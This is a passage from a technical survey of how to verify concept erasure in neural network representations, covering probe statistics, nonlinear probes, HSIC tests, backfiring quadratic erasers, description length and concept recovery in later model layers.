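A result below chance should never count as unusually thorough erasure. *MANCE* (2026) scores erasers by the absolute distance between a new probe's accuracy and the share of the most common label, so five points below counts the same as five points above. It treats results below that share as a sign of over-erasing, but a contaminated split is a simpler explanation. An easy way to check is to refit the eraser on separate data and see whether the score returns to chance. One low accuracy is not enough reason to suspect contamination, since guessing gender at random gets 50% accuracy even when the most common label makes up 53.7% of the data. An AUROC that stays below 0.5 over many seeds is much better evidence. Görgen and colleagues also suggest running the whole analysis on simulated data that contain no effect, which would expose a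 faulty split before anyone sees the real result.

### How many test examples

Even with clean splits, a probe's accuracy is only an estimate. If the true accuracy is $a$ and the $n$ test examples are independent, the 95% interval extends about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}$$

on either side. Near 50%, 1,000 test examples give 3.1 percentage points either way. An interval of one point either way takes about 9,600 examples. Even then, a true leakage of one point would produce a significant result only about half the time. Raising that to 80% takes nearly 20,000.

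When a concept is rare, the precision of a probe's AUROC depends mostly on the number of examples that have the concept. Each test fold of the X-ray experiment contained only 34 images that showed a tube but no collapsed lung. An AUROC near 0.5 from so few images is uncertain by about 0.10 either way, no matter how many images without a tube there are.

These formulas assume independent examples and a single trained probe. Several X-rays of one patient are not independent, so He et al. computed their intervals by resampling whole patients. Repeating the test with new seeds but the same test examples shows only how much the probe's training varies. Görgen et al. note that when the splits rotate so that every example is used for testing, the accuracies no longer follow the binomial distribution behind the formula.

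A report of "no significant leakage" is weak evidence on its own that a concept is gone. Suppose a probe scores 51% on 1,000 balanced examples. The 95% confidence interval runs from 47.9% to 54.1%, so the result is not significant, but the true accuracy could still be about four points above chance. A smaller test set would make a significant result even less likely, so a careless or dishonest tester could get a better-looking result by using less data.

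The stronger claim is that leakage is below a stated bound. To support it, the verifier chooses the bound before seeing the results, then checks that the upper end of the confidence interval is below it. If the bound is two points above chance, a probe that scores 50.5% on 10,000 balanced examples supports the claim for that probe, because the one-sided 95% upper limit is 51.3%. A score of 50.6% on 40,000 examples would also support it, even though that score is significantly above chance. Whether two points is tolerable depends on what the vectors are for.

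He and colleagues fixed a different kind of margin in advance. They shuffled the concept labels in the probe's training data many times and recorded how high the AUROC rose by chance. For the X-rays, the margin was 0.0785, so only an AUROC above about 0.578 counted as leakage. They describe this margin as a limit on what they could detect and warn against treating it as an acceptable amount of leakage. An AUROC of 0.57 in that experiment would have left open whether the concept was still leaking.

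### Probes that read something else

The concept may still be absent even if the probe is clearly above chance on clean splits with plenty of data. In *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) trained a language model to decide whether one sentence contradicts another. They used only examples without negation words such as "no" and "never", so nothing in this training rewarded the model for representing negation. They then trained probes to detect negation words from the model's vectors, using datasets in which negation and contradiction were correlated to different degrees.

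When the two labels agreed in half the examples, and so were not associated, the probe scored about 50%. Its accuracy rose as the labels agreed more often. The probe was presumably using contradiction, which the model did represent, to predict negation. If the labels agree 80% of the time, a probe that detects contradiction perfectly can predict negation with 80% accuracy. Kumar and colleagues also trained models to hide negation from a probe, and found that a probe's accuracy stopped falling once it was close to the rate of agreement. Complete erasure of negation would produce that accuracy, but partial erasure could too.

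Kumar and colleagues prove that a probe may use such substitutes even when the concept's own features alone classify every example correctly. Their proof concerns classifiers that place the boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples. Suppose that the task features also indicate the correct label for those nearest examples. Tilting the boundary by a small angle $\theta$ towards the task features multiplies the contribution of the concept's own features by $\cos\theta\approx1-\theta^2/2$, but adds a contribution proportional to $\sin\theta\approx\theta$. For a small enough tilt the gain exceeds the loss, so the best boundary always uses some of the task features.

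A trained probe is a poor guide for deleting a concept because removing its directions can also remove information about correlated features. Kumar and colleagues used INLP, which repeatedly deletes a probe's directions, to remove negation from a contradiction classifier that did not use it. Wherever the negation and contradiction labels were associated, the classifier's accuracy eventually fell to that of random guessing.

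Whether a probe that relies on correlated features is a false alarm depends on the purpose of the check. If an employer wants to hide gender from a recruiter, it is a problem that the recruiter can infer it from occupation, but the same kind of result would mislead a researcher asking whether a model represents gender at all. The simplest way to tell the two cases apart is to test the probe on data with equal numbers of all four combinations of concept and task label, so that the task label doesn't help in guessing the concept.

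Balancing the data by dropping examples can inflate accuracy. Snoek and colleagues found this when they dropped scans to make brain size equal between men and women, because the procedure tended to discard the cases that were hard to classify. Dropping examples at random within each of the four label combinations should avoid this, because the choice then depends only on the two labels.

### Leakage inside task groups

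An association between concept and task can also conceal leakage, as the X-ray experiment by He and colleagues shows. They divided the patients into five folds and tested on each in turn. They used data from 80% of the remaining patients for the eraser and from the other 20% for the probes, which they call attackers, and held back a tenth of each group for tuning. One attacker received only the erased vectors. Another also received a label for whether the image showed a collapsed lung, and its score counted only comparisons between images with the same diagnosis. Each attacker was the better of a linear classifier and a small neural network.

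After LEACE, the vectors still reveal something about tubes beyond the diagnosis. Among images with the same diagnosis, where the diagnosis is no help, the attacker given the diagnosis reached an AUROC of 0.771 (95% interval 0.744 to 0.797), down from 0.870 before erasure. An auditor would miss this by comparing the attacker without the diagnosis, which fell from 0.934 to 0.804, with the 0.886 that the diagnosis alone gives. The diagnosis alone scores that high because most tubes appear alongside a collapsed lung.

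The neural network accounts for most of that. The linear attacker's score alone fell from 0.822 to 0.606, and the lower end of its interval, 0.572, is just under the detection threshold. Part of the 0.606 also comes from ordinary sampling error in the eraser. To separate this error from the linear leakage caused by erasing over the whole population, He and colleagues refitted LEACE on data that included the test images, so that the tube and no-tube averages were equal there. The linear attacker still scored 0.564 among images without a collapsed lung and 0.530 among those with one. Their within-diagnosis variant of LEACE reduced these scores to 0.502 and 0.483, so the leakage is real here but fairly small.

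He and colleagues chose 100 pairs of face attributes in advance and kept the 85 for which every test fold had at least 100 images of each combination. For CLIP, one of the four image models, a linear attacker given the task label averaged 0.579 after LEACE. Across the third of pairs with the strongest association, it averaged 0.619.

A verifier needs test data with enough examples of every combination of concept and task label, including the rare ones. The verifier should also report the probe's score for each task group, because an average can hide a group in which the probe does well.

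### When the population changes

An eraser fitted on images from one hospital may be used on images from another, where a different mix of patients can make the averages unequal again. Suppose that, after erasure, one entry of the vector averages 1 for images with a collapsed lung and 0 for the others, and that a tube lowers it by 0.77 in both cases. In the New Zealand data, 11% of images without a tube show a collapsed lung, so the entry averages 0.11 for those images. Among images with a tube the share is 88%, so the average is also $0.88-0.77=0.11$. Because the two averages are equal, a linear probe can't use this entry to predict whether an image shows a tube.

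In a hospital where half the images in each group show a collapsed lung, the average is 0.5 without a tube and $-0.27$ with one. The individual images haven't changed, but a linear probe can read the concept again. A balanced test set also breaks the association, so it both stops the probe from guessing through the task label and exposes leakage that had cancelled out in the original mix.

Experience with real shifts in the data is limited. *Confound Removal and Normalization in Practice* compares ways of removing brain size and age from brain scans before predicting sex. Removing them within each round of training and testing gave a better estimate of performance on new data than removing them from the whole dataset. But when the new data came from a different source with a different mix of people, the four procedures tested gave mixed results, so a good score on the original population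 is weak evidence about performance on another.

The probe's training and test data should both come from the population where the vectors will be used, and the eraser should not be refitted. Changing only the test data would make the check too lenient. In the example above, a probe trained at the first hospital would learn nothing about tubes and would score at chance at the second, even though someone with a few thousand labels from the second hospital could easily detect tubes from the vectors.

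## Nonlinear probes and tests of independence

If a linear probe performs at chance, the vectors may still encode the concept in a nonlinear pattern, even a simple one such as a label that is the product of two coordinates. To look for such patterns, a verifier can train several kinds of nonlinear probes or test whether the vectors and the concept are statistically independent.

### What each kind of probe can find

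The common nonlinear probes make their predictions in different ways, so a pattern that is easy for one can be nearly invisible to another.

| Probe | How it predicts | Finds easily | Tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer network | Repeated weighted sums, each followed by a simple nonlinear function | Smooth combinations of many entries, including products | Very faint signals |
| Kernel machine | A weighted vote of training examples, according to their similarity to the new one | Differences at the distance scale set by its bandwidth | Much finer detail |
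| Nearest neighbours | The most common label among the closest training examples | Small clusters and near-duplicates | A signal in a few entries when many irrelevant entries dominate the distance |
| Boosted trees | A sum of many small decision trees, each a series of threshold tests on single entries | Sharp gaps and tiny differences in single entries | A signal spread thinly over many entries |

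Rescaling or rotating the vectors preserves their information but can change these scores. Nearest neighbours and kernel machines depend on distances, so multiplying one entry by a thousand makes the others count for almost nothing. Rescaling doesn't affect trees, but they test one entry at a time, so they can do poorly when a rotation spreads a clean signal over hundreds of entries. It is therefore worth running nearest neighbours on both raw and whitened vectors, and trees on both the original entries and the principal components (the directions of greatest variation).

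Simai and colleagues provide a direct comparison. Besides the biographies, they erased race from BERT's vectors for two sets of tweets. The race labels come from dialect, African-American or Standard American English, and are only a proxy for the writer's race. The task to preserve was recognising whether a tweet mentions another user (DIAL-MENTION) or whether it is happy or sad (DIAL-SENTIMENT). They then attacked the erased vectors with three kinds of probe, each trained from scratch:

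| Accuracy at predicting the erased concept | Biographies | DIAL-MENTION | DIAL-SENTIMENT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance level | 53.7% | 50.1% | 63.1% |
| Four-layer network | 55.6% | 52.9% | 64.1% |
| Kernel machine | 54.3% | 56.0% | 63.8% |
| Nearest neighbours | 56.8% | 57.3% | 62.4% |

On DIAL-MENTION, a verifier using only the network would report a leakage of 2.8 points, and one using nearest neighbours would report 7.2. No probe is strongest on every dataset, since the network does best on DIAL-SENTIMENT. Nearest neighbours score below chance there even though no split is contaminated, because the method does not fall back on the most common label when it finds no signal. Simai and colleagues conclude that their main findings do not depend on the type of probe. That is fair for two of the datasets, but on DIAL-MENTION the choice of probe changes the estimate by a factor of about two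 and a half.

The amount of search also varied by probe: seven settings for the kernel machine, two for nearest neighbours and three random restarts of a single network. Nearest neighbours found the most leakage, 7.2 points, with almost no search, so the true leakage could well be higher.

### The Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion

With a test of independence, the evaluator does not need to guess the form of the pattern in advance. The usual choice is the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC), which checks whether examples with similar vectors also tend to have similar labels.

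It needs two measures of similarity, called kernels: $k$ for vectors and $l$ for labels. A common choice for vectors is the Gaussian kernel, $k(x,x')=\exp(-\lVert x-x'\rVert^2/2\sigma^2)$, which is 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth $\sigma$ sets how quickly it falls. For labels, $l$ can simply be 1 if two labels agree and 0 if they differ. Let $(X,Z)$, $(X',Z')$ and $(X'',Z'')$ be three examples drawn independently from the population. Then

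$$\mathrm{HSIC}=\mathbb E[k(X,X')\,l(Z,Z')]+\mathbb E[k(X,X')]\,\mathbb E[l(Z,Z')]-2\,\mathbb E[k(X,X')\,l(Z,Z'')].$$

If vectors and labels are independent, every expectation of a product splits into the same product of averages, so the terms cancel. For two equally common labels, HSIC is a quarter of the difference between the average similarity of two examples with the same label and the average similarity of two with different labels.

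Suppose we apply a Gaussian kernel, $k=\exp(-\lVert x-x'\rVert^2/4)$, to the four points from the earlier example. Two draws with the same label are either the same point, with similarity 1, or opposite corners, with similarity 0.135, so their average similarity is 0.568. Two draws with different labels are always adjacent corners, with similarity 0.368. HSIC is a quarter of the difference between 0.568 and 0.368, or about 0.05. This is above zero, so HSIC detects the pattern that every linear probe trained on cross-entropy misses.

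The result depends on the kernel, though. With the linear kernel $k(x,x')=x\cdot x'$, both averages are zero and so is HSIC, even though the points determine the label completely. A kernel amounts to a list of features computed from each vector, and HSIC adds up the squared covariances between those features and the features of the label. The linear kernel's features are the entries of the vector, so a zero HSIC means that the averages are equal, which is linear guardedness. A quadratic kernel adds the products of pairs of entries, but it fails on the corners of a cube. The Gaussian kernel has infinitely many features, and their averages together determine the whole distribution. Kernels with this property are called characteristic, and a zero HSIC implies independence only when the kernels are characteristic.

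Even then the implication holds for the population, and a verifier has a sample. The standard estimate from $n$ examples is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{HSIC}}=\frac1{n^2}\operatorname{trace}(KHLH),$$

where $K$ and $L$ hold the similarities between all pairs of vectors and all pairs of labels, and $H=I-\frac1n\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^{\top}$ subtracts the averages. This estimate is almost always above zero, even for independent data, because some chance association exists in any sample. Akbari and colleagues explain why the features must be reasonably smooth: with functions of unlimited complexity, one could find a relation in any finite sample, whether or not it existed in the population.

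A permutation test shows how large the HSIC estimate gets by chance. The verifier shuffles the labels among the examples, recomputes HSIC, and repeats this several hundred times. If the value from the original labels exceeds 95% of the values from shuffled labels, the test rejects independence at the 5% level.

Simai and colleagues ran this test with 500 shuffles on held-out tweets, using 20 separate subsamples of each size. Before erasure, it rejected independence every time. After erasure, the number of rejections out of 20 was:

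| Examples per test | DIAL-MENTION | DIAL-SENTIMENT |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 2,000 | 4 | 4 |
| 5,000 | 13 | 10 |

If the erased vectors were independent of race, the test would reject independence about one time in 20 at any sample size. The vectors therefore still depend on race, although a verifier with 1,000 tweets would not have detected this. The same DIAL-MENTION eraser leaked 7.2 points to nearest neighbours.

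On DIAL-MENTION, erasure cut the held-out value of HSIC at least 84-fold, but the size of HSIC is a poor measure of how much information remains. Simai and colleagues prove that shrinking all the vectors towards zero sends HSIC to zero if the bandwidth stays fixed, while the mutual information does not change. An eraser trained to minimise HSIC could therefore lower the penalty just by shrinking the vectors, so they rescale every vector to the same length before computing it. A verifier should set the bandwidth from the erased vectors, usually to the median distance between pairs, and should also try bandwidths several times smaller and larger. With a characteristic kernel, dependence at any scale makes the population value of HSIC positive, but at the wrong bandwidth that value may be too small to distinguish from chance.

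### Equal covariances, and erasers that write the label back

Equalising a few more statistics than the average gives a condition stronger than linear guardedness but weaker than full independence. *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (Quirke and Belrose, 2025) extends the theorem about equal averages to polynomials. It shows that no quadratic predictor can beat the best constant guess if and only if every class has the same averages and covariances. The proof is the same as in the linear case, except that it treats the products of pairs of entries as additional entries.

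Their quadratic eraser, QLEACE, moves the data as little as possible while meeting this condition. It does so with a separate transformation for each class. For a single entry, it subtracts the class average $m_i$, stretches or shrinks the result so that the class standard deviation $\sigma_i$ becomes the common value $\bar\sigma$, and adds the common average:

$$T_i(x)=\frac{\bar\sigma}{\sigma_i}(x-m_i)+\bar m.$$

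To apply this, the eraser has to know the label of every example, which is a serious weakness. Suppose that two classes are equally common and that an entry is always 0 or 1. It is 1 for half of class A and for a fifth of class B. Guessing A after a 1 and B after a 0 is right 65% of the time. The standard deviations are 0.5 and 0.4, so QLEACE gives both classes an average of 0.35 and a standard deviation of 0.45:

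| Original value | After erasure, class A | After erasure, class B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.1 | 0.125 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.25 |

After erasure, no quadratic predictor trained on cross-entropy can beat a constant guess. But the two classes no longer have any values in common, so a tree with three thresholds identifies the class every time. The eraser has raised the best possible accuracy from 65% to 100%.

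Quirke and Belrose call this backfiring and observed it in trained networks. They applied QLEACE to CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and trained several kinds of image classifier on the result. Pixel values have a fixed minimum and maximum, so the original images lie within a box, and QLEACE turns that box into a differently shaped one for each class. In two modern designs, Swin and ConvNeXt, the loss stayed high for about 16 passes through the data and then fell sharply, ending lower than on the unedited images. Someone who stopped training after ten passes would have wrongly concluded that the erasure had worked. On another image dataset, even networks of two or three layers learned to use the information QLEACE had added.

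An eraser that does not receive the label cannot add information about it, because its output depends only on the original vector. A verifier should therefore check early whether the eraser uses the label when it edits an example, or only when it is fitted. Quirke and Belrose's variant without labels applies one projection to all images. It avoids backfiring but leaves some quadratic information behind, and in most cases networks learned from its output more easily than from images treated with LEACE alone.

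A third version adjusts the images directly by gradient descent until the class averages and covariances nearly match, with a penalty for moving far from the originals. The resulting pictures look almost normal, and a person can still tell a ship from a frog, whereas QLEACE itself makes pictures much harder to recognise. Averages and covariances evidently contain little of what makes a picture recognisable, so matching them is weak evidence that the class is gone.

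### How researchers tested nonlinear erasers

More ambitious erasers are meant to make a model's representations fully independent of the concept. Their developers have mostly checked them with nonlinear probes, and how far the results can be trusted depends on the details of those checks.

Akbari and colleagues built Obliviator, which trains a network to lower the HSIC between its output and the concept while keeping the HSIC between its output and the original vectors high. It then rearranges the output to make the useful information easier to preserve, and repeats both steps. After each round they trained several nonlinear probes and reported the highest accuracy, stopping when it came close to the share of the most common label. On BERT's vectors for the biographies and the two sets of tweets, probe accuracy fell to that share with Obliviator but stayed 8 to 12 points above it with the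 best competing method. They also criticise two earlier erasers that compute a kernel's features and then erase linearly among them, because this protects only against linear predictors on those features.

Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, instead look for a subspace in which vectors from different classes have the same distribution, and discard everything outside it. They measure the difference between the distributions with a kernel statistic that, for a concept with two values, equals HSIC up to a constant factor. Keeping 150 of BERT's 768 dimensions left accuracy at predicting gender at 55.9% and occupation at 65.5%. Keeping 50 lowered gender accuracy to 54.1%, close to the chance level of 53.5%, but also lowered occupation accuracy, to 54.1%.

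The method needed a linear eraser first to reach these figures. Without it, the method had trouble removing strong linear signals, and gender accuracy was still 58.8% with only ten dimensions left. Because the kernel was characteristic, a perfect match would in theory have removed the linear signal too, but training did not reach one. This is a good reason to keep a linear probe in any test of a nonlinear eraser.

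The broadest test, in *MANCE*, covers 119 settings. Thirty-nine combine 13 language models with three concepts: gender, the safety of a response, and sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The other 80 combine 40 facial attributes with two sets of attributes to preserve. The paper's eraser repeatedly trains a probe, finds the change to each vector that would most reduce the probe's success, and keeps only the part of that change that follows the natural variation among neighbouring vectors. In the language settings, LEACE left an average leakage of about 19 points to a small neural network. The strongest version of the new method left an average of 0.0 points when it was allowed to lower accuracy on the preserved concept by up to three points. Most of LEACE's leakage came from gender and safety. For sycophancy, linear erasure alone brought the network to chance.

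Two features of the procedure make a low probe score more likely. First, the eraser trains against a probe with 512 hidden units for 800 steps, but the probe that checks the result has only 128 hidden units and trains for 200 steps. An independent check would use a probe at least as strong as the one used in training. Second, the procedure scores every stage of the erasure on the test set and reports the permitted stage whose score is closest to chance. The test set has only 300 images for each facial attribute, so an accuracy near 50% is uncertain by almost six percentage points either way. With up to 60 stages to choose from, one is likely to score near chance by luck even if some leakage remains. The language settings have 2,400 test examples each, which reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it.

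Simai and colleagues used a stronger probe, with five hidden layers of 128 units. They trained it three times and kept the highest accuracy, which if anything makes the leakage look larger. But they also trained each eraser with five random seeds and reported the one with the best balance of leakage and usefulness, which makes the leakage look smaller. A test set not used to choose the seed would show how much that choice improved the reported results.

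Simai and colleagues also measured how much a probe can miss. They used MiMiC, a method for steering a model's behaviour that gives two groups of vectors the same averages and covariances. They applied it to vectors from Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model, and trained new probes to tell toxic prompts from harmless ones. Accuracy was 71.3%, compared with 86.8% on the untouched vectors and a chance level of 50%. When they inverted MiMiC's transformation and retrained the probes, accuracy rose to 84.9%. Applying a known inverse to every vector adds no information, so the first probes had missed more than 13 points of leakage. A verifier who knows how an eraser works should try to undo it before probing.

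### Information that noise destroys

Some information survives erasure so faintly that only one kind of probe finds it. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, studied this in a very small network whose workings they could follow exactly. The network compresses 16 input features into four numbers, then reconstructs the features from them. Each feature is present in 10% of inputs, with a strength between 0.2 and 1.

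They first trained the network to stop reporting one feature, B. Next they trained it only to report the other 15 features well, with B still appearing in the inputs. B's contribution to the four numbers interfered with those reports, so training shrank it, from a length of 0.2 to 0.0025. They repeated this in 30 networks and trained probes to detect B from the four numbers:

| AUROC for detecting B | Before suppression | After training the other outputs |
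|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.867 | 0.508 |
| Boosted trees | 0.931 | 0.718 |
| Boosted trees, with noise added | 0.915 | 0.506 |

When Samanta and colleagues let all the outputs, including B's, reshape the compression, the results barely changed: 0.511 for the linear probe, 0.722 for the trees and 0.502 for the trees with noise. The random noise was a tenth the typical size of the original four numbers. They describe the tree probe as exploratory and the noise as a stress test, not a model of naturally occurring noise.

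The four numbers are exactly zero when no feature is present, which helps the trees find a signal 80 times smaller than before. The 15 other features are all absent in about 21% of inputs, and in those inputs any nonzero value, however small, shows that B is present. Detecting B perfectly there and guessing in the rest would give an AUROC of about 0.68, so this probably explains most of the trees' success. It also explains why a little noise ruins their performance. HSIC with an ordinary bandwidth would probably miss the signal too, because it would barely distinguish zero from 0.0025.

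By the definition of independence, such a trace is information that is still present, and anyone who receives the exact vectors can use it. The rounding traces that Sharma and Khattar found after LEACE were also tiny, yet one kind of linear probe could recover the concept from them. If a system stores its vectors with only two significant digits, however, someone who receives the stored vectors may have no access to the trace.

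The most defensible approach is to probe the vectors exactly as others will receive them, including any rounding or noise the real system adds. If the system adds none, even a faint trace of the concept counts as leakage. A tester can add noise to see how fragile the trace is, but should report that score alongside the original one, not in place of it. Fragility is even less reassuring inside a model than in a file of published vectors, because a later layer may amplify a faint signal.

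### Does a strong probe learn the concept itself?

A long-standing objection to powerful probes is that, with enough capacity and labels, a probe may learn to compute the concept on its own. Its success then reflects what the probe has learned more than anything in the representation.

Hewitt and Liang made this objection measurable in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They gave every distinct word a random label, the same wherever the word occurred, and trained probes to predict it. Because the labels are random, a probe can only memorise them. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task. Common multilayer probes also did well on the random labels, so their high accuracy on the real task was weak evidence that the representation encoded grammar.

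The objection matters a great deal when asking whether a model has organised its representation around a concept, but it is much weaker when asking whether the information is gone. If the erased vectors are independent of the concept, no probe of any size can be expected to beat a constant guess on new examples. Extra capacity only helps the probe memorise its training data.

Probes predict the random labels in the control task successfully because the same words occur in the training and test data, and they can identify each word from its vector. If the test data contained only new words, accuracy would fall to chance. Memorisation can therefore be mistaken for leakage only when the data are split incorrectly. Above-chance prediction on properly held-out data shows that the vectors carry information about the concept, and anyone who receives the vectors can train the same probe.

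Accuracy alone does hide how hard the information is to extract, and description length tries to capture this. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020), Voita and Titov imagine sending the labels to someone who already has the vectors, using as few bits as possible. One version divides the labels into successive blocks $B_1,B_2,\ldots$ and trains a new probe on all the earlier blocks before coding each one:

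$$L=\sum_i\sum_{j\in B_i}-\log_2 p_{i-1}(z_j\mid x_j),$$

where $p_{i-1}$ is the probability given by the probe trained on the first $i-1$ blocks. For the first block the sender uses a constant guess. The total is short if a probe can learn the concept from a few examples and long if it needs many. Quirke and Belrose describe it as the area under the learning curve.

Description length still depends on the type of probe. On CIFAR-10 images with normalised pixel values, QLEACE made the description about 60% longer for a simple multilayer network, but cut it to a third of its original length for ConvNeXt. The same edited images would therefore seem well erased when tested with the simple network, but badly leaking when tested with ConvNeXt.

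Description length can also rank erasers in the opposite order from accuracy. When Saillenfest and Lemberger compared erasers on the biographies, an earlier method called FaRM had the longest description, 237 kilobits, which should mean the best erasure. Yet a probe predicted gender with 58.8% accuracy after FaRM. After their own method with 50 dimensions, the description was shorter, at 194 kilobits, but accuracy was also lower, at 54.1%.

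Their results for tweets suggest a reason to distrust such rankings. The dataset has 176,000 tweets with balanced race labels, so sending the labels without using the vectors would take at most 176 kilobits. Yet every description length they report after erasure exceeds 300 kilobits. The probes must therefore have been confidently wrong about many labels, and an eraser could score well by causing worse overfitting. A verifier who uses description length should regularise the probe (penalise it for extreme weights) and report how many bits it saves compared with a constant guess. If the probe saves none, the result is not evidence of leakage, and any further increase in description length does not indicate better erasure.

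### A probe suite, a budget and a stopping rule

No finite set of probes can establish independence, but a verifier can make the search hard to fool and easy for others to repeat. A reasonable procedure, with the three-way split from the previous section, is as follows:

1. **Fix the bound.** Choose the largest tolerable leakage and the size of the test set before training any probe.
2. **Cover different kinds of pattern.** Use a linear probe, networks with one and with several hidden layers, a kernel machine, nearest neighbours and boosted trees. Add a permutation test of HSIC at several bandwidths.
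3. **Give each family the same budget.** Twenty settings with three random restarts each would be a fair start for most vectors. Train for long enough to catch a late drop in loss like the one in the backfiring experiments.
4. **Check that the suite works.** Run it on the original vectors, then on erased vectors into which someone has planted a nonlinear signal of known strength. If the suite misses a planted leak as large as the bound, it cannot support a pass.
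5. **Try to undo the eraser.** If its formula is public and has an inverse, apply the inverse and probe again.
6. **Choose on one part and score on another.** Select the best setting in each family on validation data, and use the test set once per family.

The sixth step prevents errors from selecting probes or checkpoints on the test set. With 10,000 balanced test examples, chance alone typically moves a probe's accuracy by about half a percentage point. If the verifier used the test set to choose the best of 20 independent probes that had learned nothing, that probe would score almost a full point above 50%, which could be mistaken for leakage. Choosing the eraser's best checkpoint on the test set hides real leakage.

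The verifier can stop the search early only if the eraser fails. Once a probe's confidence interval lies entirely above the bound, testing more probes cannot change that result. If the verifier tests six families of probes, using a one-sided error rate of a little under 1% for each family's interval keeps the overall risk of a false alarm below 5%.

A pass requires that the verifier has used the whole budget, that the upper confidence limit for every family is below the bound, and that doubling the probes' training data no longer noticeably raises the best validation score. The last condition is needed because probes trained on 1,000 examples can miss leakage that they would detect with 5,000. An ordinary one-sided 95% interval for each family is enough, because all the families have to pass. If an interval contains the bound, the result is undecided and the verifier needs more test data.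 If every probe passes but the HSIC test rejects independence, the verifier can still claim that these probes extract less than the bound, but not that the concept is gone.

The tweet results show how much the range of probes can matter. With a bound of five points, the limit for DIAL-MENTION would be 55.1%. The four-layer network scored 52.9%, so a verifier who used only that probe would probably have passed the eraser. Nearest neighbours scored 57.3%, which would have failed it on a reasonably large test set.

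## Recovery further down the model

Later layers of the model process the erased vector further, so a concept that probes cannot find at the point of the edit may become readable again a few layers later. A verifier therefore has to test those layers as well as the eraser's output.

### Where the concept comes back from

Most language models, including BERT and LLaMA, are transformers. A transformer holds one vector for each token (a word or part of a word), and each layer adds information to these vectors. An attention layer collects information from other positions in the text, while an MLP layer applies a small nonlinear network to each vector separately.

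Linear erasure often leaves a nonlinear trace, which an MLP layer can convert into a form that a linear probe can read. Two MLP units are enough to do this for the four-point pattern described earlier.

An erased concept can also return through attention if the eraser edits only some token positions. Suppose the eraser removes gender from the vector at the last token of a biography, because an occupation classifier will read that vector. The vector for "she", ten words earlier, still encodes gender, and the next attention layer can copy that information to the last token.

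Editing every position prevents that, but attention can also recover the concept by combining vectors that separately contain no information about it. In a text about two people, for example, the concept might be whether they have the same gender. If the two genders are independent and evenly split, knowing one doesn't help predict whether they match. Each name's vector could then be independent of the concept, so no probe on that vector alone could detect it, but an attention layer that compares the two names could still recover it.

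### What a classifier's answers reveal

The simplest case of later computation is a single linear classifier applied to the erased vectors. Ravfogel and colleagues asked what an attacker can learn about the concept from that classifier's predictions alone.

For a classifier with two possible answers, they prove a limit on what a restricted family of predictors can recover. Each predictor computes a linear score but can output only two probabilities, say 70% for the label it favours and 30% for the other. If no predictor in the family gains more than $\varepsilon$ bits about the concept from the erased vectors, then none gains more than $\varepsilon$ bits from the answers of a linear yes/no classifier applied to those vectors.

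The proof works because an attacker who sees only a yes or a no can do just three things with it, which are to ignore it, match "yes" to one concept label, or match "yes" to the other. Each strategy amounts to a linear rule on the original vector, so it belongs to the family and guardedness already rules it out.

The restriction to two probabilities matters because LEACE guards against ordinary logistic regression, which can output any probability. On the four points, logistic regression cannot predict the label at all. But a linear classifier can answer "yes" at $(1,1)$ and "no" at the other three points. A "yes" proves that the label is $+$, and a "no" makes $-$ twice as likely as $+$. An attacker who sees only the answers is right 75% of the time and gains 0.31 bits. The theorem still holds because a predictor limited to the probabilities 75% and 25% would also gain information from the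 vectors, so the vectors were not guarded in the sense the theorem requires.

A companion result uses accuracy and is easier to apply. Suppose the data contain equal numbers of men and women, and no linear classifier can predict gender with more than 52% accuracy. Then any linear yes/no classifier outputs "yes" for men and for women at rates that differ by at most four percentage points. If the rates differed by more, predicting one gender from "yes" and the other from "no" would be right more than 52% of the time. The result holds even if men and women are unevenly distributed across occupations. However, it requires a bound on the best accuracy any linear classifier can achieve, and a logistic-regression probe can underestimate that accuracy.

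With more than two answers, the protection can fail completely. Put one cluster of points in each quadrant of a plane, with opposite quadrants sharing a concept label, and arrange the clusters so that the data are linearly guarded. Now build a classifier with one answer per quadrant and these weights:

$$\theta_1=\alpha(1,1),\quad \theta_2=\alpha(-1,1),\quad \theta_3=\alpha(-1,-1),\quad \theta_4=\alpha(1,-1).$$

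At the point $(1,1)$, the four scores are $2\alpha$, $0$, $-2\alpha$ and $0$. A softmax turns scores into probabilities by raising $e$ to the power of each score and dividing by the total. With $\alpha=1$ the correct quadrant gets a probability of 78%, and with $\alpha=3$ it gets 99.5%. The output therefore identifies the quadrant almost perfectly. A second linear classifier can then recover the concept by matching answers 1 and 3 to one concept label and answers 2 and 4 to the other.

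Ravfogel and colleagues extend this to any case where flat boundaries divide the space into regions and all the points in a region share a concept label. If the concept has two equally common values, some softmax classifier's answers can carry arbitrarily close to the full 1 bit of information about it. The classifier's scores before the softmax are linear and stay guarded. The leak comes from applying the softmax or choosing the highest score.

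This recovery is consistent with the data-processing inequality, which states that no calculation on a vector can increase its mutual information with the concept. V-information can increase because it measures only what one family of predictors can extract. An attacker who applies a linear predictor to the softmax output is applying a nonlinear function to the original vector, and linear guardedness rules out only linear predictors on that vector. In the four-quadrant example, linear V-information rises from zero to nearly 1 bit, while the mutual information was 1 bit from the start. The yes/no theorem holds because combining two rules from its restricted family gives another rule in the same family.

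Ravfogel and colleagues measured such leaks in BERT's final-layer vectors for the biographies, using about 256,000 for training and 98,000 for testing. Their eraser, RLACE, finds a projection that prevents a linear classifier from predicting gender. After erasure, the accuracy of linear probes was less than two percentage points above the share of the more common gender. The researchers then trained pairs of classifiers, in which the inner one assigned each vector one of $K$ labels and the outer one guessed gender from that label alone.

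With two labels, the stacked classifiers extracted some gender information, but less than a linear probe did from the original vectors. Ravfogel and colleagues attribute this to imperfect erasure on new data. With four to eight labels, the stacked classifiers recovered gender almost completely.

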